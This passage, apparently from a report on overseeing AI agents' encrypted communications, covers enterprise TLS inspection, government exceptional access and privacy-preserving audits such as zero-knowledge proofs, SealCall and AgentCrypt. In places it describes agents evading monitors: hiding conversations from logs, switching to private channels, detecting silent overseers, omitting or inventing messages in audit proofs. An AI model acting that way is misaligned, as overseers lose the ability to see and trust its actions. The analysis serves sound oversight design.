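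Another objection was that a device with the reused key could resume sessions it had decrypted and pose as the clients, a warning from Tony Arcieri quoted in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management* (Williams, 2018). Souppaya and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with a connection's keys can also alter its traffic or insert more. But they consider the method an improvement on the old one, which let a monitoring device pose as the server in new connections. In TLS 1.3, the server proves its identity with a different key, which the monitoring device doesn't need.

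Gillmor (2018), in *TLS clients reject static DH*, wanted clients to refuse connections to servers that reused keys. A client that received the same value, 19, from the server on both Monday and Tuesday could notice the repetition. An eavesdropper could notice it too, and might use it to link connections to the same server.

ETSI's best argument was that a ban might make security worse, because companies that couldn't inspect TLS 1.3 might block it and keep using older versions. This supports giving companies some way to inspect their own traffic, but it doesn't show that reusing b is the right way. Key theft is also a real danger. *NULL Encryption and Key Exchange Without Forward Secrecy are Discouraged* (Preuß Mattsson, 2023) refers to reports of mass surveillance that used stolen keys where connections lacked forward secrecy.

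### What NIST tested

NIST looked for methods that would work without changing the TLS 1.3 standard. It held an industry meeting in 2018, published a project plan in 2021 and released its final guide, Special Publication 1800-37, in September 2025. The authors, Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025), include employees of JPMorgan Chase and US Bank, as well as Russ Housley and Steven Fenter, who had helped to write the 2017 draft. The project built and demonstrated three options:

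| Option | What the company keeps | What a thief of one key could read |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie-Hellman keys with a limited lifetime | The reused b for each period | Every recorded connection from that period |
| Exported session keys | The keys for each connection | One connection |
| Gateways that decrypt and re-encrypt | Whatever the gateway records | Depends on the key; control of the gateway exposes all current traffic |

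The first option is the 2017 idea, but with each key pair used only for a limited period. NIST's *Build Implementation* describes how a central system creates a new key pair before each period and sends it to the server and the decrypting device. The server switches to the new pair when the period begins. The company keeps each old key only as long as it keeps the traffic that key can decrypt. If the keys changed daily, a thief who stole one could read only that day's connections, but a thief who broke into the central store might find a year's worth of keys.

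The tests covered more than reading messages. NIST's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* lists 13 scenarios, including expired certificates, malicious files, outdated software, and unexpected or unauthorised encryption. Detecting such encryption would be useful for agents too. If an agent kept a conversation out of its log, a device monitoring the hospital's network might still detect an encrypted connection that nobody had approved.

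NIST's guide is voluntary and applies only to traffic inside an organisation. Souppaya and colleagues excluded connections between a company and its customers over the public internet, and said the methods must not affect those connections. They also expected companies to tell users about the inspection. According to NIST's *Now Available*, another reason to stop using older versions of TLS is that companies can then adopt new encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.

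The banks lost the argument over the internet standard, but they can still use much the same method inside their own buildings, following NIST's guidance. That seems fair, because a bank that reuses a key between two of its own servers mostly risks its own security, though its customers' data may be on those servers. If the hospital reused a key on its connection to the supplier, anyone who stole the key could read the supplier's offers as well.

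### One firm's agents and two firms' agents

When one firm runs all the agents, it can choose whichever method is easiest to operate. When two firms run them, the method also has to be acceptable to someone who doesn't trust its operator.

| Method | Agents of one firm | Agents of two firms that distrust each other |
|---|---|---|
| Audit copies | Good, if the agents can't alter the log | The best default, with signatures and receipts |
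| Auditor in the group | Usually unnecessary, since the firm can copy the messages itself | Good for a large contract, if both firms accept the auditor |
| Decrypting gateway | Good, especially for blocking mistakes | Good if each firm runs its own; a shared gateway exposes both |
| Stored keys | Good for recorded traffic, if the keys expire | Suitable for each firm's own archive, but not for a reused connection key |

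A gateway and audit copies would probably work best for the agents inside the hospital. The gateway can block an order for 500 units, and the copies show which agent asked for it. The hospital could add limited-lifetime keys if it already had equipment for monitoring its network, but it would make little sense to buy that equipment just to recover text that the hospital's own software could save.

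With signed audit copies, neither the hospital nor the supplier has to trust the other's system. Souppaya and colleagues argue that when a connection crosses several organisations, network recordings may be the only evidence they have in common. Signed messages can provide much of that shared evidence instead, because each side can check the other's copy against a signature the other couldn't have forged. The contract should require receipts and state how long both sides keep their logs. Each side can then split its archive key among its own officers without asking the other.

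Adding an auditor to the group makes more sense when the two companies expect a dispute, or when neither trusts the other to keep a log. The companies should choose the auditor together and agree in advance what it may report and to whom. An order of 500 oximeters at 84 euros each, or 42,000 euros in total, is probably too small to justify the effort.

If a hospital's model provider encrypts the agents' messages, as OpenAI does in Codex, the hospital can't use any of these methods on them unless the provider supplies a readable copy.

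## Government access to encrypted communications

Suppose investigators suspect five suppliers' agents of agreeing never to sell an oximeter for less than 90 euros. They can order the suppliers to hand over their logs, but the order would warn the suppliers about the investigation, and the suppliers may not have kept logs. Investigators would rather read the messages as the agents send them. But if the agents use end-to-end encryption, the broker can supply only ciphertext and metadata.

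Since the early 1990s, police and intelligence agencies have complained about the same problem with people's conversations. Many of them want exceptional access, a built-in way for a government to read encrypted data under legal authority. This differs from the hospital's archive key, which three hospital officers can rebuild, because the government rather than the hospital decides who may use it, and the people whose messages the government reads may never find out.

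### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed a chip called Clipper for encrypting telephone calls. The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, had designed it to keep out eavesdroppers while letting investigators listen. Every chip had its own secret key. The government would split a copy of that key into two parts and give one to NIST, the standards agency, and the other to an office of the Treasury. This arrangement, in which a third party holds a key and may use it under set conditions, is called key escrow.

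A wiretap was supposed to work like this:

1. The two telephones agree on a fresh key for the call.
2. The chip sends a short data field with the call. The field holds the chip's serial number and the call's key, which the chip has encrypted with its own key.
3. Investigators with a court order record the call and read the serial number.
4. They present the number to NIST and the Treasury, and each releases its part of the chip's key.
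5. The two parts together decrypt the call's key, and that key decrypts the call.

The researcher Matt Blaze showed in 1994 that users could keep the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access.

Clipper already had other problems. Outside experts couldn't check the cipher because the NSA had classified it. Foreign manufacturers didn't have to use the chip, and anyone with a computer could get strong encryption software such as PGP. The administration had expected terrorists to use Clipper anyway, since they would have to talk to banks and suppliers that had it, but hardly any banks or suppliers bought it. The Department of Justice was the only significant customer for telephones with the chip, and the project had ended by 1996.

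The government kept promoting other forms of key escrow until 2000. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, attribute the end of that campaign to industry pressure during the internet boom and to political resistance, notably from the European Union. Clipper was voluntary, so its failure mostly shows that customers avoid telephones with a government key when they can buy one without. It is weaker evidence about a law that bans telephones without such a key.

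### CALEA and Salt Typhoon

In 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone carriers to build their systems so that, under a court order, they can isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to investigators. However, a carrier does not have to decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless the carrier provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A telephone company could therefore sell end-to-end encryption, keep no keys, and comply with the Act by delivering ciphertext.

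CALEA also exempts "information services", such as email. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the Act to broadband providers and internet telephone services that connect with ordinary phone numbers. Third Way's *Weakened Encryption* points out that Congress has not imposed similar duties on internet communications platforms, despite repeated requests from law enforcement. A 2020 bill that would have required technology companies to be able to decrypt data under a warrant never reached a vote. The broker between the hospital and the supplier probably provides an information service too, so CALEA wouldn't require it to prepare for wiretaps.

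Wiretap systems can also be useful to foreign intelligence services, as the United States learned in 2024. Hackers whom American officials link to the Chinese state, and whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into telecom companies. The White House eventually counted nine American companies among the victims. According to the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, the hackers stole call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. Such information could tell a foreign intelligence service which of its spies the FBI was watching.

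The hackers got in partly through known weaknesses in ordinary network equipment, and they reached much more than the wiretap systems. They might well have broken in without CALEA, but the wiretap systems it required were unusually valuable to them. CISA responded by advising senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. The FCC ruled in January 2025 that CALEA also requires carriers to secure their networks, then withdrew the ruling that November.

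In one earlier case described by Abelson and colleagues, unknown eavesdroppers used the lawful-access function of a Vodafone switch to tap 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. In Italy, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. When the NSA tested telephone switches built to comply with wiretap mandates, it found security problems in every one.

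### A silent extra participant

Two technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed a way to give officials access without escrowed keys. *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (Levy and Robinson, 2018) suggested that a messaging company could, under legal authority, silently add an official to a group chat or call, since the company usually decides which devices belong to a conversation.

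Suppose Alice and Bob are the only people in a chat. Alice's app normally gets Bob's key from the company and uses it to encrypt her messages. Under a warrant, the company would also supply an official's key, and the app would encrypt each message for both Bob and the official. The app would have to leave the official off the list of participants and suppress the notice that somebody had joined. The conversation would still be end-to-end encrypted, but with an extra "end", as Levy and Robinson called it.

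They compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone lines, and noted that many early digital exchanges used their conference-call feature for wiretaps. A member of the provider's staff would take part in every request, which would limit how widely the method could be used. They accepted that investigators could not expect access every time, and called government-controlled global key escrow "catastrophically dumb". They also wanted some form of public audit. They thought relying entirely on hacking suspects' devices would be worse, because governments would have to collect software flaws instead of getting them fixed.

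In May 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, signed an open letter against the idea. They objected that the apps would have to mislead users about who was in a conversation. Some apps let two people compare codes to check that nobody has substituted a key, and a company would have to falsify that check too. Levy replied that the proposal was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion. *Talking in the Dark*, an academic paper on how to conduct the debate, calls it the "Ghost Proposal", and the name is still used. No government is publicly known to have ordered a company to adopt it, but British orders of this kind are secret.

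Levy and Robinson were right that their method does not change the cipher. But encryption protects Alice only if she knows whose keys her app is using. One of their principles was that exceptional access should not fundamentally change the trust between a provider and its users, and an app that shows a false list of participants seems hard to reconcile with that.

### The case against exceptional access, and the replies

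*Keys Under Doormats* is still the best-known technical case against exceptional access. Its 15 authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of public-key encryption. They were responding to James Comey, then director of the FBI, and David Cameron, then the British prime minister. Cameron had said that Britain should not allow a means of communication that the government could not read even with a warrant.

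Abelson and colleagues considered a design that encrypts each message's key twice, once for the recipient and once for an escrow agent. Such a system loses forward secrecy. Anyone who steals the escrow agent's private key can decrypt all recorded messages that used it, however carefully the users deleted their own keys. If police want to look back a year, a year of messages is at risk. A hospital whose agents conduct 2,000 negotiations a week, with 20 messages in each, would expose

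2,000 × 20 × 52 = 2,080,000 messages.

A new escrow key each month would cut the loss from one stolen key to about 173,000, but a thief who broke into the store of old keys could still get them all.

Engineers normally protect a key this valuable by keeping it offline or splitting it among several people. Abelson and colleagues argued that police wanted access too quickly for these precautions. They also expected the added complexity of an access function to create new flaws, particularly because secrecy would make the function hard to test. Even ordinary encryption software is hard to get right. The Heartbleed bug, a single missing check in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years and left 17% of websites vulnerable to data theft. Weak ciphers that American export rules had required in the 1990s were still causing security problems in 2015.

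Abelson and colleagues thought jurisdiction might be the biggest obstacle. If Britain can demand access to messages on an American company's service, China can too, and somebody has to decide which governments qualify. Levy and Robinson accepted that this was hard. They wanted the countries where the companies are based to set minimum standards for foreign requests, so the companies wouldn't have to judge each government themselves.

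Comey responded to the security argument by saying that companies should design access in from the start, because a patchwork added later would be worse. Levy and Robinson replied that no real system is perfectly secure. Users already trust a provider to write decent code, protect its signing keys and keep intruders out of its development network. A provider that can do all this could perhaps run a narrow access system without making its users much less safe. This is a fair answer to the claim that exceptional access would destroy security completely. But a well-run company may be more willing to take on a new risk for its customers' benefit than for a police force's.

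The two sides also disagree about how badly investigators need access. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps might be intelligible. Abelson and colleagues pointed out that this never happened, and that police had far better surveillance in 2015 than in the 1990s. The European Commission now estimates that around 70% of popular chat platforms have end-to-end encryption, and that 85% of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence. Encryption therefore probably hinders many cases, but these figures don't show how many fail because of it, since police may still solve a case using metadata, a witness or a seized phone.

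### Seized phones and messages in transit

At times, the FBI took a softer position than Comey's speeches suggested. At a National Academies workshop, its representative James Baker emphasised that encryption had made investigations harder but that the bureau did not intend to impose any particular solution on the public.

In 2018 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*. The report made no recommendation for or against exceptional access. It listed eight questions to ask about any proposal, covering how well it would work, its effects on security, privacy and trade, its cost, whether it fitted existing law, how other countries would react, and who would oversee it. The questions are useful mainly because most proposals have been too vague for anyone to answer them.

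In 2019, a working group at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, got further by narrowing the problem. Its members included cryptographers and former security officials, among them Baker. Carnegie's *Encryption Policy Key Takeaways* rejects two "straw men": that people should stop looking for ways to access encrypted information, and that police can't protect the public without access to all of it. The group expected no single approach to suit every technology. It thought the most promising subject for discussion was data on phones that police had already seized. For messages in transit, it found no approach that seemed likely to balance the competing interests.

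Physical possession explains much of the difference. Police who need the phone itself can search only one device at a time, and the owner usually knows it's gone. A system for reading messages in transit could be used on thousands of people without their noticing. Baker later went further than the group and urged law enforcement to embrace strong encryption because of the threat from hostile states.

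### Britain's orders to Apple

The most important current dispute is in Britain. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the government to give a company a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The government gave Apple one about its iCloud storage service. By default, Apple holds the keys to iCloud backups and photos in its data centres, so it can decrypt this data for police. A user who turns on Advanced Data Protection (ADP) keeps those keys only on their own devices, so Apple can no longer decrypt the data.

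The Washington Post reported the order in February 2025, and Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain the same month. The order would cover iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to later court papers cited in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. American politicians objected strongly, and President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about with China. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, writes that Britain dropped the demand under this pressure, then revived it for British users only.

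The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance, dismissed Apple's first challenge in October 2025. Liberty (2026), a human rights group with its own case against such notices, announced in August that the tribunal had told it about a second complaint by Apple.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. The government had argued that even confirming this would damage national security. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the tribunal rejected that argument because it inferred that the government had authorised newspaper briefings about the notice, so hostile actors would learn little new from official confirmation. The tribunal agreed that publishing the notice's contents would be harmful. It hasn't yet considered whether the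 notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing on that in the first half of 2027.

Apple argues that the Act doesn't let the government regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Martin (2026) quotes a government spokesperson who answered that a judge can already authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the notice only requires Apple to "maintain the ability" to help. Both positions have some merit. Apple can decrypt a user's backups until the user turns ADP on, so the government is asking it not to give up an ability it has. But for accounts that already use ADP, Apple would have to get back keys it designed the system not to hold.

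So far the order seems to have removed ADP from Britain without creating a back door. British users who already have ADP will eventually have to turn it off, though Apple had set no deadline by November. People elsewhere can still use it, though its availability in mainland China is uncertain.

### Podchasov v. Russia

Apple's human rights argument has some support from *Podchasov v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2024. In 2017 the Russian security service ordered the messaging app Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram refused, saying that these users had turned on end-to-end encryption and that it couldn't decrypt their messages without weakening the encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov and other Telegram users challenged the order in Russia and lost. Podchasov then took the case to the European Court.

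The court held unanimously that Russia had violated the right to respect for private life and correspondence. It accepted that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages risked forcing providers to weaken encryption for all users, including people not suspected of anything, and found the duty disproportionate to its aim. It also criticised the law for requiring everybody's communications to be stored and for having poor safeguards against abuse.

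The judgment will probably not protect many Russians, because Russia left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, in 2022. The reasoning matters more for Britain, which is still a member. The British government could argue that its own system is different because a minister and an independent judge both approve the most intrusive warrants. That would answer the criticism of Russia's safeguards, but not the objection that weakening encryption for six suspects weakens it for everyone.

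### The EU's roadmap and message scanning

The European Commission also wants lawful access, but has so far not proposed a back door. Its *Commission presents Roadmap for effective and lawful access to data* (2025) promised measures on cross-border interception by 2027 and new decryption technology for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030. It also promised a technology roadmap on encryption in 2026, which the Commission doesn't appear to have published by early December. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* found no indication that the Commission would propose a law requiring companies to break encryption.

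The encryption roadmap is meant to find ways for police to read encrypted data while safeguarding cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Security specialists doubt that anyone can do both. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, reported that specialists at one meeting applauded when someone called it a roadmap for "a square that is also round". That criticism applies to any promise of secure access to messages in transit, but it is a little unfair to methods that leave encryption alone, such as examining a seized phone. EFF and more than 80 other signatories asked the Commission to change course.

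A separate EU bill concerns child sexual abuse material. The Commission's 2022 proposal, which opponents call Chat Control, would have let authorities order messaging services to scan encrypted content. Negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagree about whether services may voluntarily scan other messages for new abuse images and for adults grooming children, and whether a judge must approve searches of named suspects. The next negotiating session is on 8 December. A temporary law allows services to voluntarily scan messages without end-to-end encryption until April 2028.

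Other countries have gone further. India can order large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message in serious cases, though not to reveal its content. China's counter-terrorism law requires telecom and internet companies to give the authorities technical interfaces and help with decryption.

### From people's messages to agents' messages

Nobody wrote these proposals and laws with AI agents in mind, and work that applies lawful access to agents seems scarce, so the comparison with agents is largely inference. The Commission's summary of its roadmap mentions AI only as a tool to help police sort seized data. Standards from telecom bodies such as ETSI and 3GPP specify how a carrier identifies a target and delivers the intercepted traffic. They were designed for subscribers with telephone numbers or accounts, but a supplier might run forty agents and replace their keys every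 week.

Applied to the five suspected suppliers, the main designs would work roughly like this:

| Method | What would have to happen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Key escrow | The agents' software leaves a copy of each key with a third party | A supplier can run software that doesn't |
| Wiretap-ready intermediary | The broker delivers the agents' traffic | The traffic is ciphertext |
| Silent participant | The broker adds an official, and the agents' software hides it | The suppliers control the software |
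| Order to a model provider | The provider saves a named customer's prompts and replies | A supplier can run a model on its own hardware |
| Order to an operator | The supplier hands over its log | The order warns the supplier, which may have no log |

The last two methods have no good equivalent for two people with an encrypted app. Only those two people have their messages in plaintext, and in the United States a suspect can often refuse to help by invoking the right against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court ruled in 1906 that corporations have no such privilege and must produce their records even if the records incriminate them. The law can also require companies to create records, as SEC rules do for brokerages.

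The order to a model provider may be the most useful for a secret investigation, because an agent on a rented model sends the provider every message it reads. Congress made price-fixing cases eligible for wiretaps in 2006, and American judges can approve those wiretaps and direct companies to assist. It is untested whether these powers cover model providers. If they do, investigators could read a cartel's messages without breaking or weakening the encryption between its agents. The argument that encryption leaves police unable to read messages is therefore weaker for agents than for people.

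Abelson and colleagues stressed that their objections apply to systems that give access to plaintext as well as to those that escrow keys. Governments could easily repeat the mistake of CALEA by requiring every model provider to build a permanent interception function. One intruder might then read the negotiations of thousands of companies. A provider that saves one customer's text in response to an individual order creates a much smaller target, though it would still need to protect the list of customers it was watching.

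### Passwords and signatures

A stolen escrow key is more dangerous when it unlocks the messages of AI agents. Besides the secrets found in a person's chats, the thief may find passwords, as the intruders on Moltbook could have done, and use them to place orders or open a company's files. An agent may have access to email, purchasing and a bank account at once, so a single message could expose much more than the conversation it belongs to.

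Abelson and colleagues also object that an escrow agent could forge messages as well as read them, because much modern encryption uses the same temporary key to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. This objection is easier to meet, because MLS also requires each sender to sign its messages with a separate private key. Police with only the escrowed message keys could read the order for 50 oximeters but could not change it into a valid order for 500.

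An escrow law that covered signing keys as well as encryption keys would undermine the messages' value as evidence. If a supplier's agent had signed an offer to fix prices, the supplier could argue that the police had the agent's key and might have forged the offer. Investigators therefore have their own reason to keep signing keys out of escrow.

### Software that ignores the law

Clipper's designers expected criminals to use it because everybody else would. Levy and Robinson similarly didn't expect criminals simply to switch messaging apps once they knew that access existed, because the big services are so widely used. People do tend to stay on the apps their friends use, since installing an obscure one is a nuisance and persuading a whole family to install it is harder.

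Agents have much less reason to stay. The five suppliers only need to reach one another to fix prices, and one programmer could switch all their agents to different software in an afternoon. The programmer wouldn't have to write that software, because A2A, SLIM and Chapman's Atom are all open source. The suppliers could even keep using the official channel for ordinary sales and add a private one for the cartel. If they ran an open-weight model on their own servers, an order to a model provider wouldn't affect them either.

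Software could also detect a silent participant by comparing the members of an MLS group with the expected list every time a key changes, a check that people would get bored of making. In Chapman's draft an agent's name is its key, so the broker can't decide which agent a name refers to. An official could still secretly read messages through an agent that a vendor hosts and updates, but a vendor with that much control could copy the plaintext directly without adding anyone.

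A mandate would still catch some offenders, because many businesses will buy a finished agent from a large vendor and never change its settings, and a careless cartel may leave evidence in an ordinary log. But Abelson and colleagues' worry about honest users remains. The hospital would obey the law and accept the extra risk to its messages, while the suppliers most determined to break the law would be the most likely to escape it.

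### The people behind the agents

Some agents have access to a great deal of information about the people they act for, which matters if governments want to read agents' messages more freely than people's. To find a time for a meeting with Bob, Alice's calendar agent may read about a medical appointment, a job interview and a custody hearing, and some of these details may end up in its messages or prompts. *Podchasov* concerned the privacy of people who use a service, and they lose that privacy when a government reads their messages, even if software wrote them.

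The British government's comparison with a parcel works for one offer from the supplier's agent. Reading a year of prompts from Alice's agent is more like searching her home, diary and filing cabinet at once. A warrant could specify the agents, dates and subject, and the provider could leave out passwords and anything else the investigators don't need. Investigators of the suspected cartel would then receive the suppliers' messages to each other about prices during the weeks in question, and not every conversation their agents had with hospitals.

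## Checking encrypted messages without reading them

Suppose the hospital's auditor wants to know only whether the agreed price for the oximeters was within the agent's limit. A copy of the messages would show this, but it would also reveal the price, the limit and everything else the two agents wrote. Cryptographers and chip makers have developed several ways to give an overseer the answer without the text. All of them require the overseer to take something on trust, and some are still too slow or too limited for everyday use.

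### A price under a hidden limit

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Here the hidden data are the price of 84 euros and the limit of 90, and the statement is that the price is no higher than the limit.

The hospital's software first makes a commitment to each number. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the auditor can't see the number inside, and the hospital can't change it later. The software uses two public numbers, g and h, and a fresh random number for each envelope:

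C(price) = g^84 × h^r

C(limit) = g^90 × h^s

The calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, as in Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Without the random r, an auditor could calculate g^80, g^81 and so on until one matched.

The auditor then divides one commitment by the other:

C(limit) / C(price) = g^(90 − 84) × h^(s − r) = g^6 × h^(s − r).

The result is a commitment to the difference, although the auditor still can't see that the difference is 6. The hospital has to prove that this hidden number lies between 0 and 127. The claim needs an upper bound because, in arithmetic with remainders, −1 looks the same as some enormous positive number. The proof has three steps:

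1. The software writes 6 as seven binary digits, 0000110, and commits to each digit.
2. It proves that each commitment holds either 0 or 1, without revealing which.
3. The auditor combines the seven commitments, counting each digit at its place value, and checks that together they make the difference.

If the agent had paid 91, the difference would be −1, and no seven binary digits add up to that.

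The second step relies on a way to prove that you know a secret without showing it. A commitment to 0 is simply h^t for some random t, so the hospital can show that an envelope holds 0 by proving that it knows t. Suppose h is 4, the prime is 23 and t is 7. The commitment is then 4^7, which leaves 8. The software picks another random number, 5, and sends 4^5, which leaves 12. The auditor sends back a random challenge, say 3, and the software answers with 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. The auditor checks that

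4^26 = 12 × 8^3.

Both sides leave a remainder of 3, so the answer is right. The 5 hides the 7, and someone who didn't know the 7 could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The numbers used in practice are far longer, which makes guessing virtually impossible.

To prove that a value is 0 or 1, the software runs this procedure for both possibilities at once. It can choose one of the two challenges, but the two must add up to the auditor's number, so it can fake only one of the answers.

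A proof of this size takes about a kilobyte and a few milliseconds on an ordinary computer. The auditor doesn't have to be online, because the software can derive the challenge from a hash of the earlier values.

The auditor has to trust that the hospital committed to the true figures. The hospital could commit to a price of 84 and pay 95. To prevent that, the supplier should check and sign the price commitment, since it knows the price. The hospital should also hand over the commitment to its limit before the bargaining starts, so that it can't choose a limit afterwards to fit the price.

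Even valid proofs can reveal too much if the auditor may ask for many of them. If the auditor could ask whether the price was at most any number it chose, seven yes-or-no answers would identify any whole-number price from 0 to 127. It would first ask whether the price was at most 63. If the answer was no, it would ask whether the price was at most 95, and it would keep halving the range until one price was left.

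### Counting messages to tools

*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) applies such proofs to the Model Context Protocol, through which agents use tools and exchange messages. It describes two proofs that would help in a billing dispute. One shows how many tokens an agent used (tokens are the pieces of text by which model providers charge). The other shows that an output answers a particular request, without revealing the request.

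The software they built and measured only checks that messages, which can be up to 64 bytes long, follow a fixed format and belong to one of eight types, and counts the messages of each type. The auditor gets the counts, a hash of every message and a proof that the counts are consistent with the hashed messages. From these, the auditor could learn that an agent had sent five messages of one type and three of another, but not how many tokens the agent had used or which model had written a reply.

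Jing and Qi tested proofs covering 1 to 512 messages. The time to make a proof grew faster than the number of messages, while the time to check one hardly changed. They then ran eight-message sessions with three language models and reported an overhead below 4.14%. It isn't clear what this percentage measures, because they apply it to making the proof in some places and to checking it in another. The agents make their proofs after a session ends, so this doesn't slow the conversation.

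An auditor who used this system would have to trust whoever set it up. Proofs of this type need public parameters generated by an authority, which could forge proofs if it kept the secret values used to create them. The auditor would also have to trust the agent, since the agent supplies the hashes and could leave out an awkward message or invent all eight. Hashes from the other side of the conversation would expose either deception.

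The hashes are also less private than they look, because they include no random number like the r in the hospital's commitment. If a message contains only its type, as in the format the software checks, there are only eight possible messages. The auditor can hash all eight and see which one matches. Including a random number in each hash would fix this.

### Scoring a planned action under encryption

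Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. The auditor did something similar when it divided one sealed envelope by another and got a sealed difference. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces SealCall, which uses homomorphic encryption to let an outside security firm judge what an agent is about to do without seeing it.

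Suppose the hospital's agent is about to send a message to the supplier. The check works like this:

1. Software that the hospital controls turns the agent's instructions, the planned action and the relevant history into a list of numbers, and encrypts the list.
2. The security firm's server compares the list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns encrypted scores.
3. The hospital's software decrypts the scores, takes the highest and blocks the action if it reaches a threshold.

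To compare two lists, the server multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. With lists of only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the score is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96,

where 1 would be a perfect match. The version that Luo and colleagues timed used 256 numbers per list and 16 unsafe examples.

They tested detection on 1,252 planned actions, 535 of them unsafe, from publicly available safety tests of agents. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe actions a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

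| Scoring method | F1 | Safe actions blocked | Time per encrypted check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SealCall's comparison with examples | 0.840 | 11.2% | 0.18 seconds |
| Logistic regression | 0.913 | 8.9% | 0.04 seconds |
| Support vector machine | 0.905 | 5.2% | 15.3 seconds |

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, was faster and more accurate than SealCall's comparison. But the comparison identifies a particular unsafe example, which a person can inspect. With a threshold meant to block at most 10% of safe actions, SealCall caught 82.3% of the unsafe ones but blocked 15.3% of the safe ones.

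Encryption did not make the decisions any worse. In 760 comparisons, the encrypted and unencrypted versions always reached the same verdict. But it did make scoring about 9,000 times slower, since the same calculation on plaintext takes 19 millionths of a second. The whole check averaged 0.66 seconds without network delays, mostly because turning text into numbers is slow. Each check also sends 0.331 megabytes and receives 0.131. If the hospital checked 40,000 messages a week, it would exchange

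40,000 × 0.462 MB ≈ 18.5 gigabytes.

That is manageable, but the false alarms would be a bigger problem, because blocking 11.2% of 40,000 harmless messages would leave staff with 4,480 to review.

SealCall did much worse when only the agent's permissions changed. Luo and colleagues built 80 test situations in which the planned action stayed the same, but a change in permissions, such as the authorised recipient or purpose, determined whether it was safe. Each situation required four decisions. SealCall didn't get all four right in any situation, while random guessing would have done so in about five. For example, the hospital might allow its agent to send a price list to its accountants but not to the supplier, and SealCall could easily miss the difference.

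The security firm never learns the verdict, because only the hospital can decrypt the scores. SealCall therefore suits an operator that wants outside expertise, but not a regulator that distrusts the operator. The hospital also has to trust the firm's server to do the calculation, since the server could return a made-up, reassuring score instead.

### AgentCrypt's levels and its compliance agent

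SealCall tries to recognise an unsafe action. *AgentCrypt*, from researchers at J.P. Morgan, instead assumes that a language model will sometimes make mistakes with private data and tries to make those mistakes harmless. The version of December 2025 has four levels of protection:

| Level | What the software does | How the hospital might use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends plaintext | Giving a delivery address |
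| 2 | Encrypts each item for the roles allowed to read it | Sending the price limit to finance staff |
| 3 | Calculates a result and encrypts it for people allowed to read every input | Averaging the prices of ten orders |
| 4 | Calculates with data that stay encrypted | Finding the lowest of several sealed bids |

From level 2 upwards, ordinary software does the encryption and the model can't switch it off. If the model fetches the wrong person's salary, the recipient gets an encrypted message but not the key to open it. In tests at level 4, the agents chose the right data and tool in more than 85% of scenarios, and none of the mistakes exposed protected data. In a later revision with three levels, results were correct in about 84% of 914 scenarios.

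This protection depends on each item having a tag that states who may read it. The researchers removed tags from some of the data and sent 120 queries that needed them, and the software stopped every time before returning anything. But the software can't detect a wrong tag, so if a clerk marked the hospital's price limit as public, anyone could get it.

The researchers also tested a compliance agent, which comes closer to an overseer. It sits between the agent that talks to the user and the agent that works with the data. It logs requests, blocks improper ones, decrypts the answers and re-encrypts them for the user. A language model reads the decrypted text instead of a human auditor, so the hospital would have to trust the model and whoever runs it.

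The compliance agent reliably blocked requests from one person for another's information. But it let through questions about who ranked highest or lowest, such as which student had the worst score, even though its instructions prohibited them too. *AgentCrypt* still counts privacy as preserved in these tests, because the encryption rules applied whatever the compliance agent did. For an overseer who relied on the agent to enforce its instructions, however, letting those questions through was a failure.

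Other mistakes came from dividing up the work. When two agents each had half of the databases, the system chose the wrong database in about 8% of scenarios. In one case, an agent answered questions about patients' allergies from a database of clinical trials and never consulted the agent that had the patients' records.

Calculating with encrypted data can also be slow. Sorting 50 encrypted values took about 150 seconds on a rented four-processor machine. A hospital could wait that long to rank bids in a weekly tender, but two agents bargaining with each other probably couldn't.

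### Proving what somebody sent

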